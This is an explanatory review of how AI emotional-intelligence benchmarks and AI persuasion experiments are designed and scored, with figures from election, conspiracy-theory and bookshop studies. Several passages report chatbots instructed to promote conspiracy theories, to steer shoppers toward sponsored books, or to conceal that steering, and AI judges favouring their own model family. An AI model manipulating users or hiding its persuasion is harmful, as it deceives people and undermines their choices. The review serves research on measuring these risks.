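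In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five emotional intelligence tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original validation studies. They outscored people on every test, by 18 to 30 percentage points. These models were current in December 2024 and January 2025, so newer ones probably score too high for the tests to distinguish them well.

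The full item lists of three of the tests are online, so the models may have been trained on them. But the models scored highest, at 86%, on a test whose items are under copyright, so memorization is less likely to explain all of their success. Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests. Raters found that 88% of its scenarios did not closely resemble any original. When 467 people took both versions of a test, the new versions were about as hard overall as the originals, and people who did well on one tended to do well on the other (a correlation of 0.46). The model was evidently doing more than recalling answers, though picking the best of five replies is still easier than writing one.

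### Rating how strongly someone feels

Another kind of test has no single right option. *Emotional Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the SECEU, a test of 40 short stories that each evoke mixed feelings. In one, a model aeroplane crashes a minute after take-off, and the girl who built it finds a part she could improve. The test-taker divides ten points among four feelings: expectant, excited, joyful and frustrated.

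The standard is the average answer of 541 university students, which for this story was 3.56, 3.09, 1.78 and 1.57. A test-taker's score is the distance from that average, calculated as the square root of the sum of the four squared differences. Answers of 4, 3, 2 and 1 are 0.76 away, while someone who assumes that a crash is simply upsetting and answers 2, 2, 1 and 5 is 4.0 away. Over all the stories, the students' average distance was 2.79 and GPT-4's was 1.89. Wang and colleagues converted GPT-4's distance to an "EQ" of 117, higher than 89% of the students.

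The original EQ-Bench, which Samuel Paech released in 2023, applies the same idea to dialogue. In an invented example, two sisters argue about selling their late mother's house until the younger one tells the older one to do as she likes. The model then rates how angry, relieved, guilty and amused the younger sister feels, and its score depends on how close its ratings are to the reference ratings.

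Scoring against a crowd rewards common answers, so an unusually perceptive person could lose points by noticing something most people miss. In a mildly reassuring check, Wang and colleagues gave the test to three people known for their high emotional intelligence, whose average score beat 99% of the students. But models can also get good scores in ways that people don't. Vicuna, an early open model, scored slightly above the human average, though the stories it did badly on were unrelated to the ones people found hard. Koala scored well below average, but its pattern of difficulty was the most similar to people's of any model tested.

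### Reasoning about a scenario

EmoBench, which Sahand Sabour and colleagues published in 2024, tests whether a model can reason about an emotional situation. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents FACET, a newer test of this kind with 480 items in both English and Chinese. In one scenario, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without explaining what is wrong with it. The junior colleague asks in reply whether the senior employee has any specific suggestions. Most models interpreted this question as expressing hurt, but according to the answer key it expresses dislike or dissatisfaction. The nine models tested were generally poor at recognizing feelings that people hide, and none got more than 38.3% of those items right in English.

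FACET also includes open-ended dialogue, where Lv and colleagues rank models by comparing their replies in pairs. In one case, a woman had prepared a candlelit anniversary dinner, and her husband came home late without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. The reply from ByteDance's Doubao addressed that contrast and put her hurt into words. GPT-5's reply briefly acknowledged her feelings and then offered a list of solutions.

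The results of such comparisons are converted into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. In Chinese dialogue, Kimi K2 was rated 389 points above GPT-5. Under the usual formula, GPT-5 should win about 10% of their comparisons, and it won 11.5%, excluding draws. GPT-5 ranked second of the nine models at recognising and reasoning about emotions in both languages, but in dialogue it ranked eighth in English and last in Chinese. Knowing what someone feels is evidently a different skill from replying well, at least as these tests measure them.

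### Role-play marked by another model

Later versions of EQ-Bench dropped the intensity ratings and had models write replies instead. The third version has 45 scenarios, most with three user messages fixed in advance, according to LLM Stats' *EQ-Bench* page. The scenarios cover topics such as parenting, relationship conflict and tension at work, and the model has to describe what it and others are thinking and feeling. In an invented example, a father writes that his teenage daughter has stopped speaking to him since he read her diary, and he wants help getting her to apologise for what she wrote about him. A good reply would take his hurt seriously and also tell him that he owes her an apology.

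A judge model, Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default, compares two models' replies on eight criteria, including empathy, depth of insight, social dexterity and whether the reply validates or challenges the user as the scene requires. EQ-Bench turns these comparisons into an Elo score. The judge also rates warmth, but that rating doesn't count towards the score. Separating the two is sensible, although a judge biased towards a warm tone might still give warm replies higher marks for empathy.

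### AttuneBench and its real conversations

In all the tests described so far, someone other than the user decides what the user feels or needs. Pareto, which helped build AttuneBench, argues in *Introducing AttuneBench* that only the person in a conversation knows what they felt and what kind of reply they wanted. The test therefore uses 200 real conversations that eleven US adults had with chatbots and then annotated themselves.

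Before each conversation, the participant rated their mood on a standard list of twenty feelings, including "proud" and "nervous". They then received a random topic, such as debt or siblings, and exchanged at least five messages with one of eight chatbots without knowing which. Whenever their mood shifted, they could tag the message with a feeling and rate its strength from 1 to 7.

After the conversation, participants reviewed each of the chatbot's replies in turn. For each one, they answered at least ten yes-or-no questions from a set of 36, such as whether the chatbot had tried to guide or direct them. They answered each question twice, once about what the chatbot did and once about what they would have preferred. The chatbot then used these preferences to write a second reply, and participants wrote their own ideal reply. Finally, they compared the original and the two new replies in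 pairs.

The eleven tested models read these conversations one turn at a time, without seeing later turns, and tried to predict the participant's annotations. Suppose a participant complains that her brother never visits their father, and the chatbot suggests a family meeting. The model might have to predict that she felt irritable, that she hadn't wanted advice, and that she preferred the second reply to the first.

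Lubrano and colleagues combine the predictions into one score from 0 to 100:

Composite = 100 × (0.24E + 0.49V + 0.27H)

E (emotion tracking) is the average of two measures of how well the model predicted the mood tags. The first counts only exact matches and penalizes both missed and wrong tags. The second gives partial credit for near misses, such as "jittery" for "nervous", based on how close the two feelings are in pleasantness and intensity.

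V, for evaluation, averages the model's accuracy on three kinds of question: what the chatbot did, what the participant would have preferred it to do, and which of two replies the participant liked better. Random guessing would score 0.5 on the third.

H covers the whole conversation. It averages how well the model predicted the participant's mood at the end, how well it predicted their ratings of the chatbot on the four branches of emotional intelligence, and its score on four questions. These ask what the participant wanted from the conversation, how clear their emotions were, how well the replies fitted their needs, and what felt wrong if the fit was poor.

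In an invented example, a model scores 0.10 for exact tags and 0.30 with partial credit on one conversation, so E is 0.20. It scores 0.85 on what the chatbot did, 0.80 on what the participant wanted and 0.60 on preferred replies, so V is 0.75. Its three scores for the whole conversation are 0.15, 0.78 and 0.42, so H is 0.45. The composite is 100 × (0.24 × 0.20 + 0.49 × 0.75 + 0.27 × 0.45), or 53.7.

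### Close totals, different skills

The eleven models' average composite scores range from 50.1 to 54.3. The gaps are small, but 35 of the 55 pairs of models differ by more than chance would explain, and the models form roughly three tiers. The models differ much more on some of the separate measures, and their rankings on these measures are largely independent of one another.

| What the model had to do | Highest | Lowest |
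|---|---|---|
| Composite (0–100) | Claude Opus 4.6, 54.3 | Grok 4, 50.1 |
| Predict which reply the user preferred | Claude Opus 4.7, 0.646 | Qwen 2.5 72B, 0.450 |
| Judge what the chatbot did | Mistral Large, 0.862 | Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.832 |
| Judge what the user wanted it to do | Mistral Large, 0.827 | Claude Opus 4.7, 0.767 |
| Predict mood tags, with partial credit | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.278 | Mistral Large, 0.227 |
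| Predict the user's four-branch ratings | Qwen 2.5 72B, 81.6% | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 69.8% |

Across all 2,200 combinations of model and conversation, scores for predicting the preferred reply had close to zero correlation with scores for judging what the user wanted (−0.10) and with partial-credit scores for mood tags (−0.04).

The composite therefore depends heavily on how much each skill counts. The gap between the best and worst models at predicting preferred replies accounts for 3.2 points, which is most of the overall range. The gaps on the two mood-tag measures together account for about one point. A model can lead AttuneBench without being especially good at recognising what people feel. Opus 4.6 has the highest composite but comes tenth of eleven on mood tags when they are scored with partial credit. On the AttuneBench leaderboard, the makers recommend reading all of a model's scores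 instead of relying on the composite.

People also find it hard to predict which reply a user preferred. On seven of the conversations, three annotators picked the preferred reply 50%, 63% and 72% of the time, while the models averaged 54%. The annotators agreed with one another on only 58% of these choices. One annotator had taken part in one of the seven conversations weeks earlier, and matched only 60% of their original choices when judging it again. This is a single case, but it suggests that users' preferences are a somewhat inconsistent standard.

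Among the published AttuneBench totals, GPT-5.5 (53.7) and Opus 4.7 (53.6) come closest to Opus 4.6. For the third version of EQ-Bench, LLM Stats lists only two models, xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking (1586) and the standard Grok 4.1 (1585). These are Elo scores, which are meaningful only relative to the other models in the comparison, so 1586 can't be compared with an AttuneBench total such as 54.3. Both lists predate the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

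### Emotional skill or general ability

A high score may just reflect a model's general ability. In 2023, models' scores on the original EQ-Bench had a correlation of 0.97 with their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics, so the two tests ranked models in almost the same order. Lubrano and colleagues cite EQ-Bench's strong correlation with general reasoning tests as a reason to doubt that it isolates emotional intelligence.

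That figure needs some care, though, because the models of 2023 ranged from ones that could barely follow instructions to GPT-4, and scores on almost any two language tests will correlate strongly over such a wide range. For the same reason, shoe size predicts spelling quite well in a school that takes children from four to sixteen. Among people, scores on emotional intelligence tests are much less closely related to verbal knowledge. In Schlegel and colleagues' five samples, scores on the original tests had an average correlation of 0.24 with vocabulary scores.

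Scores on the newer tests also track general ability less closely. GPT-5 did poorly in FACET's dialogues, which is hard to explain if these ratings measure only how capable a model is. Taste may partly explain this, since some people would prefer GPT-5's practical suggestions to a sympathetic paragraph.

### Bias in AI judges

When one model marks another's replies, the score also depends on the judge's preferences. A Claude model might favour writing that resembles its own, which would help other Claude models on EQ-Bench. EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* site includes a separate test of AI models as judges of creative writing, with columns for each judge's bias towards its own work and towards that of other models in its family.

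People may also prefer different replies from the ones AI judges favor. RP-Bench, a community project on the quality of role-play, collected 2,013 votes from 338 people and compared the resulting model ranking with rankings from AI judges. The correlations were between −0.31 and −0.07, so the judges' rankings did not help predict which models people liked. The judges' verdicts also depended on which reply came first. This is weak evidence about EQ-Bench, since people may enjoy a role-play for reasons that have little to do with emotional skill.

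Using several models as judges may help. *Language Model Council* (2024) had a large group of models write an open-ended emotional intelligence test, answer it and mark one another's answers. Their combined ranking agreed with a human one. Combining judges can average out each model's bias toward its own style, but not a bias that all the models share.

AttuneBench uses an AI judge, Mistral Large, to mark the replies that the tested models draft, but Lubrano and colleagues treat these marks as supplementary and leave them out of the composite score. They had good reason to, because when three of the models wrote out their reasoning first, the judge gave their drafts higher marks, but the models became no better at predicting which replies the participants preferred.

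### Small and narrow samples

Using real participants avoids some of these problems, but AttuneBench has only eleven, all native English speakers. Each contributed between 2 and 50 conversations, and three of them contributed 128 of the 200. Most of the conversations are short, and 119 were with one older chatbot, GPT-4o mini. Lubrano and colleagues checked whether the main results held for each participant separately. One of the two Opus models was best at predicting preferred replies for seven of the eleven, so the pattern was fairly consistent but did not hold for the other four.

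The models were also worse at following the moods of the five participants with a mental health diagnosis, averaging a partial-credit score of 0.20, compared with 0.31 for the other six. With so few people, the gap may reflect individual differences more than diagnosis. Lubrano and colleagues suggest that the list of twenty feelings may fit some people's emotions less well than others'. If so, the test would be partly responsible for this group's lower score.

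The tests with human norms have larger samples, but those samples are narrow in other ways. The students Wang and colleagues tested were all between 17 and 30, so an EQ of 117 is high only compared with young people at university. Two of the five tests that Schlegel and colleagues used have norms from Australian undergraduates.

Scores also depend on the language of the test. On FACET's recognition and reasoning items, all nine models scored higher in Chinese than in English, including the American ones. GPT-5 got 57.6% of the hidden emotions right in Chinese and 31.9% in English. The two languages may express restrained feelings differently, or the items may have lost some meaning in translation. Either way, a score from one language is a poor basis for claims about users who speak another.

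### No measure of persuasion

None of these tests measures whether a user's beliefs or choices changed, and most don't involve a user. Alfonso and the girl with the aeroplane are fictional characters, and the messages sent to the model in EQ-Bench's role-plays are the same however well or badly it replies.

In AttuneBench, real people talked to eight mostly older chatbots, but the eleven scored models only received transcripts of those conversations. Participants rated their moods before and after, but not their opinions or intentions, and there was no control group. Of the 36 questions, the two closest to persuasion are whether the chatbot tried to guide or direct the participant and whether it used language that could heighten their emotions. A researcher could use the answers to count how often a chatbot tried to influence someone, but not to tell whether it succeeded.

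## How a shift in belief is measured

Researchers measure whether a conversation changes people's beliefs by asking about those beliefs before and after it, and comparing the answers with those of people who talked about something else. Most experiments on AI persuasion use some version of this design, but differences in the details can double a reported effect or make it look several times larger.

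### The standard experiment

In an invented example, researchers test whether a chatbot can win support for charging drivers to enter a town centre. Participants first rate the statement "The council should charge drivers to enter the centre" from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). A computer then randomly splits them into two groups. For ten minutes, the treated group talks with an AI that argues for the charge, while the control group talks with an AI about whether dogs are better than cats. Everyone then rates the statement again.

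Researchers call the conversation about pets an active control. With a passive control, the second group would only answer the question twice. Ten minutes with any chatbot might cheer people up, and Petty and his co-authors found in their pen experiment that a good mood alone can raise a rating. Both groups chat for the same length of time, so any difference between them is more likely to come from the arguments about the charge.

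A control group also helps researchers distinguish a change in belief from regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme answers to be followed by less extreme ones. In Teng, Zhong and colleagues' (2026) *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 people used a 9-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. High ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on average and low ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4, but regression to the mean alone would move ratings in the same directions.

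The same people's ratings didn't change after neutral conversations about other acts, but those ratings started near the middle of the scale, where regression to the mean has little effect. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out regression to the mean. Neutral conversations about acts with equally extreme starting ratings would have been a more direct check.

### Calculating the effect

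Researchers usually estimate the persuasive effect with an equation like this one:

post = a + b(treatment) + c(pre) + error

Here "pre" and "post" are a person's ratings before and after the conversation, and "treatment" is 1 for the treated group and 0 for the control group. The constant a sets the general level, c describes how closely later ratings follow earlier ones, and the error is what the rest of the equation does not explain. The persuasive effect, b, is the average difference in later ratings between treated and control people who started from the same rating.

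Suppose, again with invented numbers, that average support for the charge rises from 40 to 54 in the treated group and from 41 to 42 in the control group. The treated group gained 14 points and the control group gained 1 without hearing any arguments, so subtracting one gain from the other gives an effect of 13. The equation instead compares the final ratings, 54 and 42, and corrects for the treated group's slightly lower start. If c is 0.9, then b = (54 − 42) − 0.9 × (40 − 41) = 12.9.

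The correction is tiny here, but including the first rating also makes the estimate much more precise. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of equation. In its US experiment, the equation accounted for 94% of the variation in people's final ratings, nearly all of it because the first rating was included. Without that rating, the experiment would have needed roughly sixteen times as many participants for the same precision.

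### Choices that change the number

The wording of the question determines whether an experiment measures an attitude, such as agreement that a council should charge drivers, or a belief, such as confidence that a charge would reduce traffic.

A single question is quick, but the answers can be ambiguous. In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had US voters rate their preference from 0 for Kamala Harris to 100 for Donald Trump. Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, who refereed the study, objected in the published reviews that a rating of 50 could mean liking both candidates, disliking both or not caring. They also suspected that making people weigh the candidates against each other might inflate the effect. Averaging the answers to several questions reduces the influence of any one careless answer, but it can dilute the effect if the persuader addressed only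 some of the questions.

The size of a measured shift depends on the comparison group. Some studies have no neutral group and instead compare people who talked to AIs arguing for opposite sides. If each AI moves people 5 points toward its side, the two groups end up 10 points apart, and a reader who takes that gap as the effect of one conversation will think the effect is twice as large as it is.

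An average rise of 5 points could come from everyone moving by 5 or from one person in ten moving by 50. Counting the people who change sides helps distinguish these cases. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* scored people who held an economic misconception from 0 to 4, giving 0 to anyone who switched to the view most economists hold. This makes switching easy to see, but people who switched hesitantly get the same score as those who switched firmly.

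Researchers may report the shift in points or divide it by the standard deviation of people's ratings. A 10-point shift is 0.25 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 40, but 1.0 if it is 10 because people's ratings started close together.

### Three elections and a ballot question

The US experiment had 2,306 participants and took place before the 2024 presidential election. Each person chose the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them in a candidate and wrote about it. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for either Harris or Trump, chosen at random. The AI could search the internet and was instructed to be positive, respectful and fact-based.

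People who talked to the pro-Trump AI ended up 2.9 points closer to Trump than those who talked to the pro-Harris AI (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.7). Lin and colleagues found much larger gaps in two 2025 elections, with 10.0 points among 1,530 Canadians (7.5 to 12.6) and 9.9 points among 2,118 Poles (6.7 to 13.2). They suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump that more information made little difference.

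All three figures are gaps between the effects of opposing AIs. In Poland, the AI that argued for Karol Nawrocki moved people 5.2 points towards him, about half of the 9.9-point gap.

A shift on the scale may not change anyone's vote, since a devoted supporter can drop from 100 to 98 and still vote the same way. Lin and colleagues therefore also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. Stated votes for Harris were 3.1 percentage points higher among people who talked to the pro-Harris AI than among those who talked to the pro-Trump AI, and stated votes for Trump were 2.2 points higher in the pro-Trump group. In Canada, the corresponding gaps were 8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre. The study didn't measure actual votes, and the researchers told participants about the persuasion before election day to avoid influencing them.

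A smaller experiment, in which about 500 people in Massachusetts discussed a ballot question on legalising psychedelic drugs, did include an active control. Strong opponents who talked to an AI in favour ended up 14.8 points more supportive than those who talked to a control AI. Strong supporters who heard the case against ended up 5.6 points less supportive than their control group. Among strong opponents, support for legalising drugs in general rose by 7.6 points, and views on cannabis hardly changed. A scale that averaged all these questions would have shown a smaller effect than the ballot question did.

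Lin and colleagues also tried removing parts of the AI's approach. When they told it to avoid facts and evidence, it mostly told stories instead, and the gap between the opposing AIs shrank by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 in Poland. A referee pointed out that the instructions also banned critical thinking and reason-based persuasion, so the loss of facts may not explain the whole drop. In Poland, telling the AI not to tailor its arguments to the person made no detectable difference (−1.6 points, interval −6.0 to 2.9). The interval is too wide to rule out a useful benefit from tailoring, which is one of the main ways emotional skill could help a persuader.

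### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI is better at correcting false beliefs than at spreading them. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true. The researchers kept only people whose ratings fell between 25 and 75. An AI was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory in a conversation that typically lasted five to ten minutes.

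| AI model | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only true claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

With most models, the truth had no consistent advantage. The exception was GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory even when instructed to promote it, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points.

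The average shifts were similar in size, but in the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points towards the AI's side, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. People also found the AI that promoted the theory more collaborative and thought its arguments were stronger, although it moved them no further on average. Ratings of how agreeable a persuader seems are therefore evidently an unreliable guide to how much it persuades.

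GPT-4o was less persuasive in arguing for conspiracy theories when told to be truthful, partly because it sometimes argued against them instead. Even when it promoted the theory, it was about a third less effective than the standard version. It could still mislead people by picking suggestive facts and leaving out context. Only 5.9% of its supporting claims in these conversations were rated false.

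These experiments had no neutral group. Costello and colleagues left one out because earlier studies with the same method had found almost no change among people who discussed an unrelated topic. Splitting the 25.7-point gap between the two groups in the first experiment into a 13.6-point rise and a 12.1-point fall assumes that a neutral group would have barely changed here too. The gap itself doesn't depend on that assumption, because participants were randomly assigned to the groups.

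The 13.6-point rise equals 1.19 standard deviations, about four times the average effect of a fear appeal. But the researchers had excluded everyone with a firm view, which left a standard deviation of about 11 points. Among the US voters, the standard deviation was a little over 40 points, judging from the published regression, so the same rise would be roughly 0.3 standard deviations.

After the second rating, the researchers told participants who had heard the AI argue for a theory that it might have used false information. A second AI with the full transcript then rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second experiment, one participant's confidence that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the conversation, then fell to 10% after the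 correction.

This is encouraging, but the correction came within minutes, and people heard an admission of deceit along with the rebuttals. Someone misled by a chatbot at home is unlikely to get either. The researchers also didn't check whether belief in the theory returned later.

### Answers given to please the researcher

A participant who has just heard an AI argue for a toll on drivers can probably guess which way the researchers expect their rating to move. Some people will change their rating out of politeness, which psychologists call a demand effect. An active control doesn't solve this problem, because a control group that talks about dogs and cats gets no hint of which answer the researchers expect.

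One remedy is to disguise the study's purpose. Lin and colleagues told participants that the study was about how people and AI interact and that the AI was neutral, and revealed the truth afterwards. A Nature Asia summary (2025) describes participants as aware that the AI would try to persuade them, which doesn't match those instructions. Many may still have realized its aim after it praised one candidate for three rounds.

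Costello and colleagues argue that demand effects are not a serious problem in online experiments, and offer some evidence of their own. In their fourth experiment, participants also wrote mock social media posts and rated how likely they would be to share them. AIs that argued for a theory raised belief in it substantially, but had much less effect on what people were willing to post. If participants had only been trying to please the researchers, the AIs should have had a large effect on both. This argument has some force, though a person might humour a researcher when rating a belief and still be careful about what they would post under their own name.

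Teng and colleagues concluded that participants were unaware of the persuasion because the participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, since people can notice that someone is arguing with them without finding that person more convincing than a neutral speaker. Asking participants to guess the purpose would have been a better test of awareness.

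Separating the question from the conversation should help more. Kalla and Broockman measured the effects of canvassing through surveys that seemed unrelated to it. Researchers can also record what people do, such as buying or donating something, which takes more commitment than moving a slider.

### Dropout and paid attention

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but people can drop out. If the most stubborn opponents of the road charge get annoyed with the chatbot and quit, those who remain will look more persuadable than the original group. The control group loses fewer of these opponents because few people get annoyed enough to quit a conversation about pets.

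Researchers can check whether more people drop out of one group than another. In the US voter experiment, 2,306 of the 2,457 people who answered the opening questions finished, and Lin and colleagues found no sign of uneven dropout. Dropout was also even in the conspiracy experiments. Different kinds of people might still leave each group even when the numbers are equal, so researchers can also check whether those who stay have similar backgrounds across groups.

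A stricter method is to count everyone assigned to a conversation and assume that those who left didn't change their minds. In the US experiment, where 6% left, this assumption would shrink the 2.9-point gap only to about 2.7 points. It would shrink the gap much more if dropout were heavier.

Participants in online panels are paid to complete a task, so they read messages they might ignore at home. They have also chosen to take part, and in the conspiracy experiments people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. Suppose a campaign invites voters to chat with its AI and only one in twenty accepts. If those who accept shift by 10 points, the average effect on everyone invited is half a point. An experiment that randomises the invitation and measures everyone who receives it would capture this average effect.

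Some paid participants are inattentive, which usually makes an effect look smaller. When Lin and colleagues excluded 65 people who failed an attention check, the US gap rose from 2.9 to 3.0 points. Costello and colleagues screened out bots and inattentive people before assigning anyone to a conversation, which keeps the groups comparable but makes the sample less like the general public.

### Whether the change lasts

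A rating taken a minute after a conversation may reflect arguments that the person will forget within days. Researchers can check for this by asking for a second rating later, but this reintroduces the problem of dropout, and a faded effect is harder to detect.

Lin and colleagues contacted their US participants again more than a month later, and 84% responded. They estimated that 34% of the immediate change in candidate preference remained, or 25% if everyone who didn't respond had gone back to their original view. They based these estimates on whether people who had moved further right after the conversation were still further from their starting point at the follow-up.

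This method can detect smaller effects, but it loses the advantage of random assignment. Someone who gave a careless first answer and corrected it eight minutes later would also appear lastingly persuaded. In a direct comparison of the two randomly assigned groups, the remaining effect on candidate preference was about 0.7 points, or 26% of the original, and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The groups still differed by 3.0 percentage points in intended votes for Harris, but not in intended votes for Trump.

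In the much smaller study of moral judgements, the shifts had not faded after two weeks. Follow-ups can also run longer, and one tracked people for ten months after they had talked with expert human persuaders or AI. Without such follow-ups, a large immediate effect may be a poor guide to what people will believe when they come to act.

### Simulated listeners and automated benchmarks

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so some researchers replace the people with data or with another AI. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2024) introduced PersuasionBench, which uses about 1.57 million pairs of old tweets. The tweets in each pair were posted by the same company within 45 days of each other and had similar meanings but different numbers of likes. In some tasks a model predicts which tweet got more likes,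 and in others it rewrites the less popular one.

Comparing tweets from one account removes much of the influence of the company's fame. But people who like a tweet often already approve of the company, and users weren't randomly assigned to see particular tweets. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a model can change a belief. The benchmark also doesn't test conversation.

AI judges are more useful for describing a conversation than for predicting its effect. Costello and colleagues used one to decide whether a chatbot had tried to persuade someone, and AI judges agree with human coders on such judgements 84% of the time. In RP-Bench, however, AI judges couldn't predict which models people preferred for role-playing.

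The most ambitious substitute is a simulated listener, an AI that plays the person being persuaded and reports how its "belief" changes. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared such simulations with real people, who rated their agreement with a claim after every message from GPT-5. Roughly half of the people barely changed their ratings, while the rest changed theirs a lot early on and then partly reversed the change. Ratings taken only before and after the conversation would have missed this pattern, but asking for one after every message may itself affect how people respond.

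An ordinary language model told to play the listener did not behave much like these people. Moore and colleagues therefore built a simulated listener around a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs in which a change to one alters the probability of others. For example, a listener who becomes more convinced that short videos damage attention also becomes more likely to agree that social media is making people stupid. The program splits each message into separate claims, updates the beliefs those claims affect, and then writes a reply.

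On a 100-point test of how human the conversations and belief changes looked, this listener scored 81, real people scored 80 and the ordinary language model scored 65. But another AI model, GPT-5.4, gave the scores, so they show only that GPT-5.4 rated the listener as humanlike. The choice of listener also changed how leading AI models ranked as persuaders. A developer who relied on one simulated listener could therefore pick the wrong model as the most persuasive, and would need an experiment with real people to detect the mistake.

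## How a change in purchases, donations and other actions is measured

To measure whether a conversation changes donations, researchers have to give participants some money and see what they do with it, because a participant can move a slider ten points towards a charity without donating anything. Real choices also depend on things that a rating leaves out, such as what else the money could buy and how long a form takes to fill in.

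Choices are harder to measure precisely than ratings. Lin and colleagues asked voters for the same rating before and after a conversation, which let them remove most of the random variation. People usually pick a book or sign a petition only once, so researchers have no earlier choice to compare with. A yes-or-no outcome also gives less information than a position on a 100-point scale. When Salvi and colleagues planned their bookselling experiment, they calculated that they needed about 400 people in each group to detect a difference of roughly 10 percentage points.

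### Ways to record a choice

The simplest method is to count how many people pick the product that a chatbot recommends. The count is more informative if they expect to receive the product. In *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026), 576 Americans chose between pairs of products on a screen, but nobody bought or received anything. Participants who first talked about sustainability with a voiced avatar, such as a beluga whale or a likeness of Greta Thunberg, picked more of the sustainable products than those who used a text chatbot or had no conversation. These clicks are closer to ratings than to purchases, and anyone who has just talked about sustainability for five minutes can guess which product they are expected to pick. Even so, choices and ratings gave different results, since all four avatars changed choices but only the whale raised environmental attitudes compared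 with no conversation.

A keep-or-cash offer tests how much people want what they picked. Suppose a chatbot persuades someone to choose a kettle, and the researcher then offers them a few pounds instead. If they take the money, they probably didn't want the kettle much. But the offer tests only one price, so it can't distinguish someone who values the kettle slightly above that price from someone who values it far more.

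Willingness to pay is the highest price a person would accept for a product. People may answer carelessly if nothing depends on their answer, so economists often use the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method. A shopper names the highest price she would pay for a kettle, and a computer then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than her figure, she buys the kettle at the drawn price. Otherwise, she doesn't buy it. Her best answer is her true maximum, because a lower figure could lose her the kettle at a price she would have paid, and a higher one could make her overpay. If people who talked to the chatbot would pay £31 on average and a control group would pay £27, the conversation raised the kettle's value to them by an average of £4.

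Researchers can measure donations by paying participants a bonus and letting them give some of it away. Asking which charity should receive the researchers' own money is a weaker test because it costs participants nothing. For petitions, researchers can count everyone who agrees to sign, or only those who then enter their details. The stricter count is better because many people who intend to act never do. Studies of manipulation have used financial decisions similarly.

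### A bookshop with secret sponsors

Salvi and colleagues studied 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each person browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle books, averaging $7.40 in price, and chose one to receive after the study. A random fifth of the books were sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better than the others on average, and people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

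The researchers built five versions of the shop. The first was an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The second was a chatbot that showed five books at a time, put the sponsored one first and described them all neutrally. In the third, the chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books. The last two kept those instructions, but the fourth also warned people in advance and labelled the books "Sponsored", while the fifth told the chatbot to hide what it was doing. Each chatbot ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

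| Version of the shop | Picked a sponsored book | Kept the book over $1 | Kept it after debriefing | Accuracy at naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 33.1% | 31.8% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 30.3% | 27.0% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 37.6% | 32.4% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 38.8% | 33.8% | 35.1% |
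| Persuasion with concealment | 40.7% | 38.2% | 33.0% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books first made little difference. People using search chose sponsored books at a rate statistically indistinguishable from the 20% expected by chance, and the neutral chatbot did not reliably increase that rate. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised the rate by 34.4 percentage points over the neutral chatbot (95% confidence interval 25.4 to 43.3). This comparison best isolates the effect of the instruction because both groups used the same interface and saw sponsored books in the same position.

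Labels lowered sponsored picks by 5.7 points, but the interval runs from a 15.2-point drop to a 3.8-point rise, so labels may have had no effect or may have prevented a fair share of the persuasion. Salvi and colleagues ran the labelled and concealed versions in February 2026, two weeks after finishing the other three. They recruited people the same way both times, so the two groups were probably similar, but who saw a label was not entirely random.

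Concealment more clearly weakened persuasion. It reduced sponsored picks by 20.5 points, largely because the chatbots toned down tactics that might have revealed the persuasion. Sponsored picks were still 18.3 points higher than with the search page.

The success rate of the openly persuasive version ranged from 47.6% with GPT-5.2 to 67.9% with Claude Opus 4.5. Only about 80 people used each model in each version, and none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All five models could evidently steer people, but the experiment was too small to rank them by persuasiveness.

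### A book or a dollar

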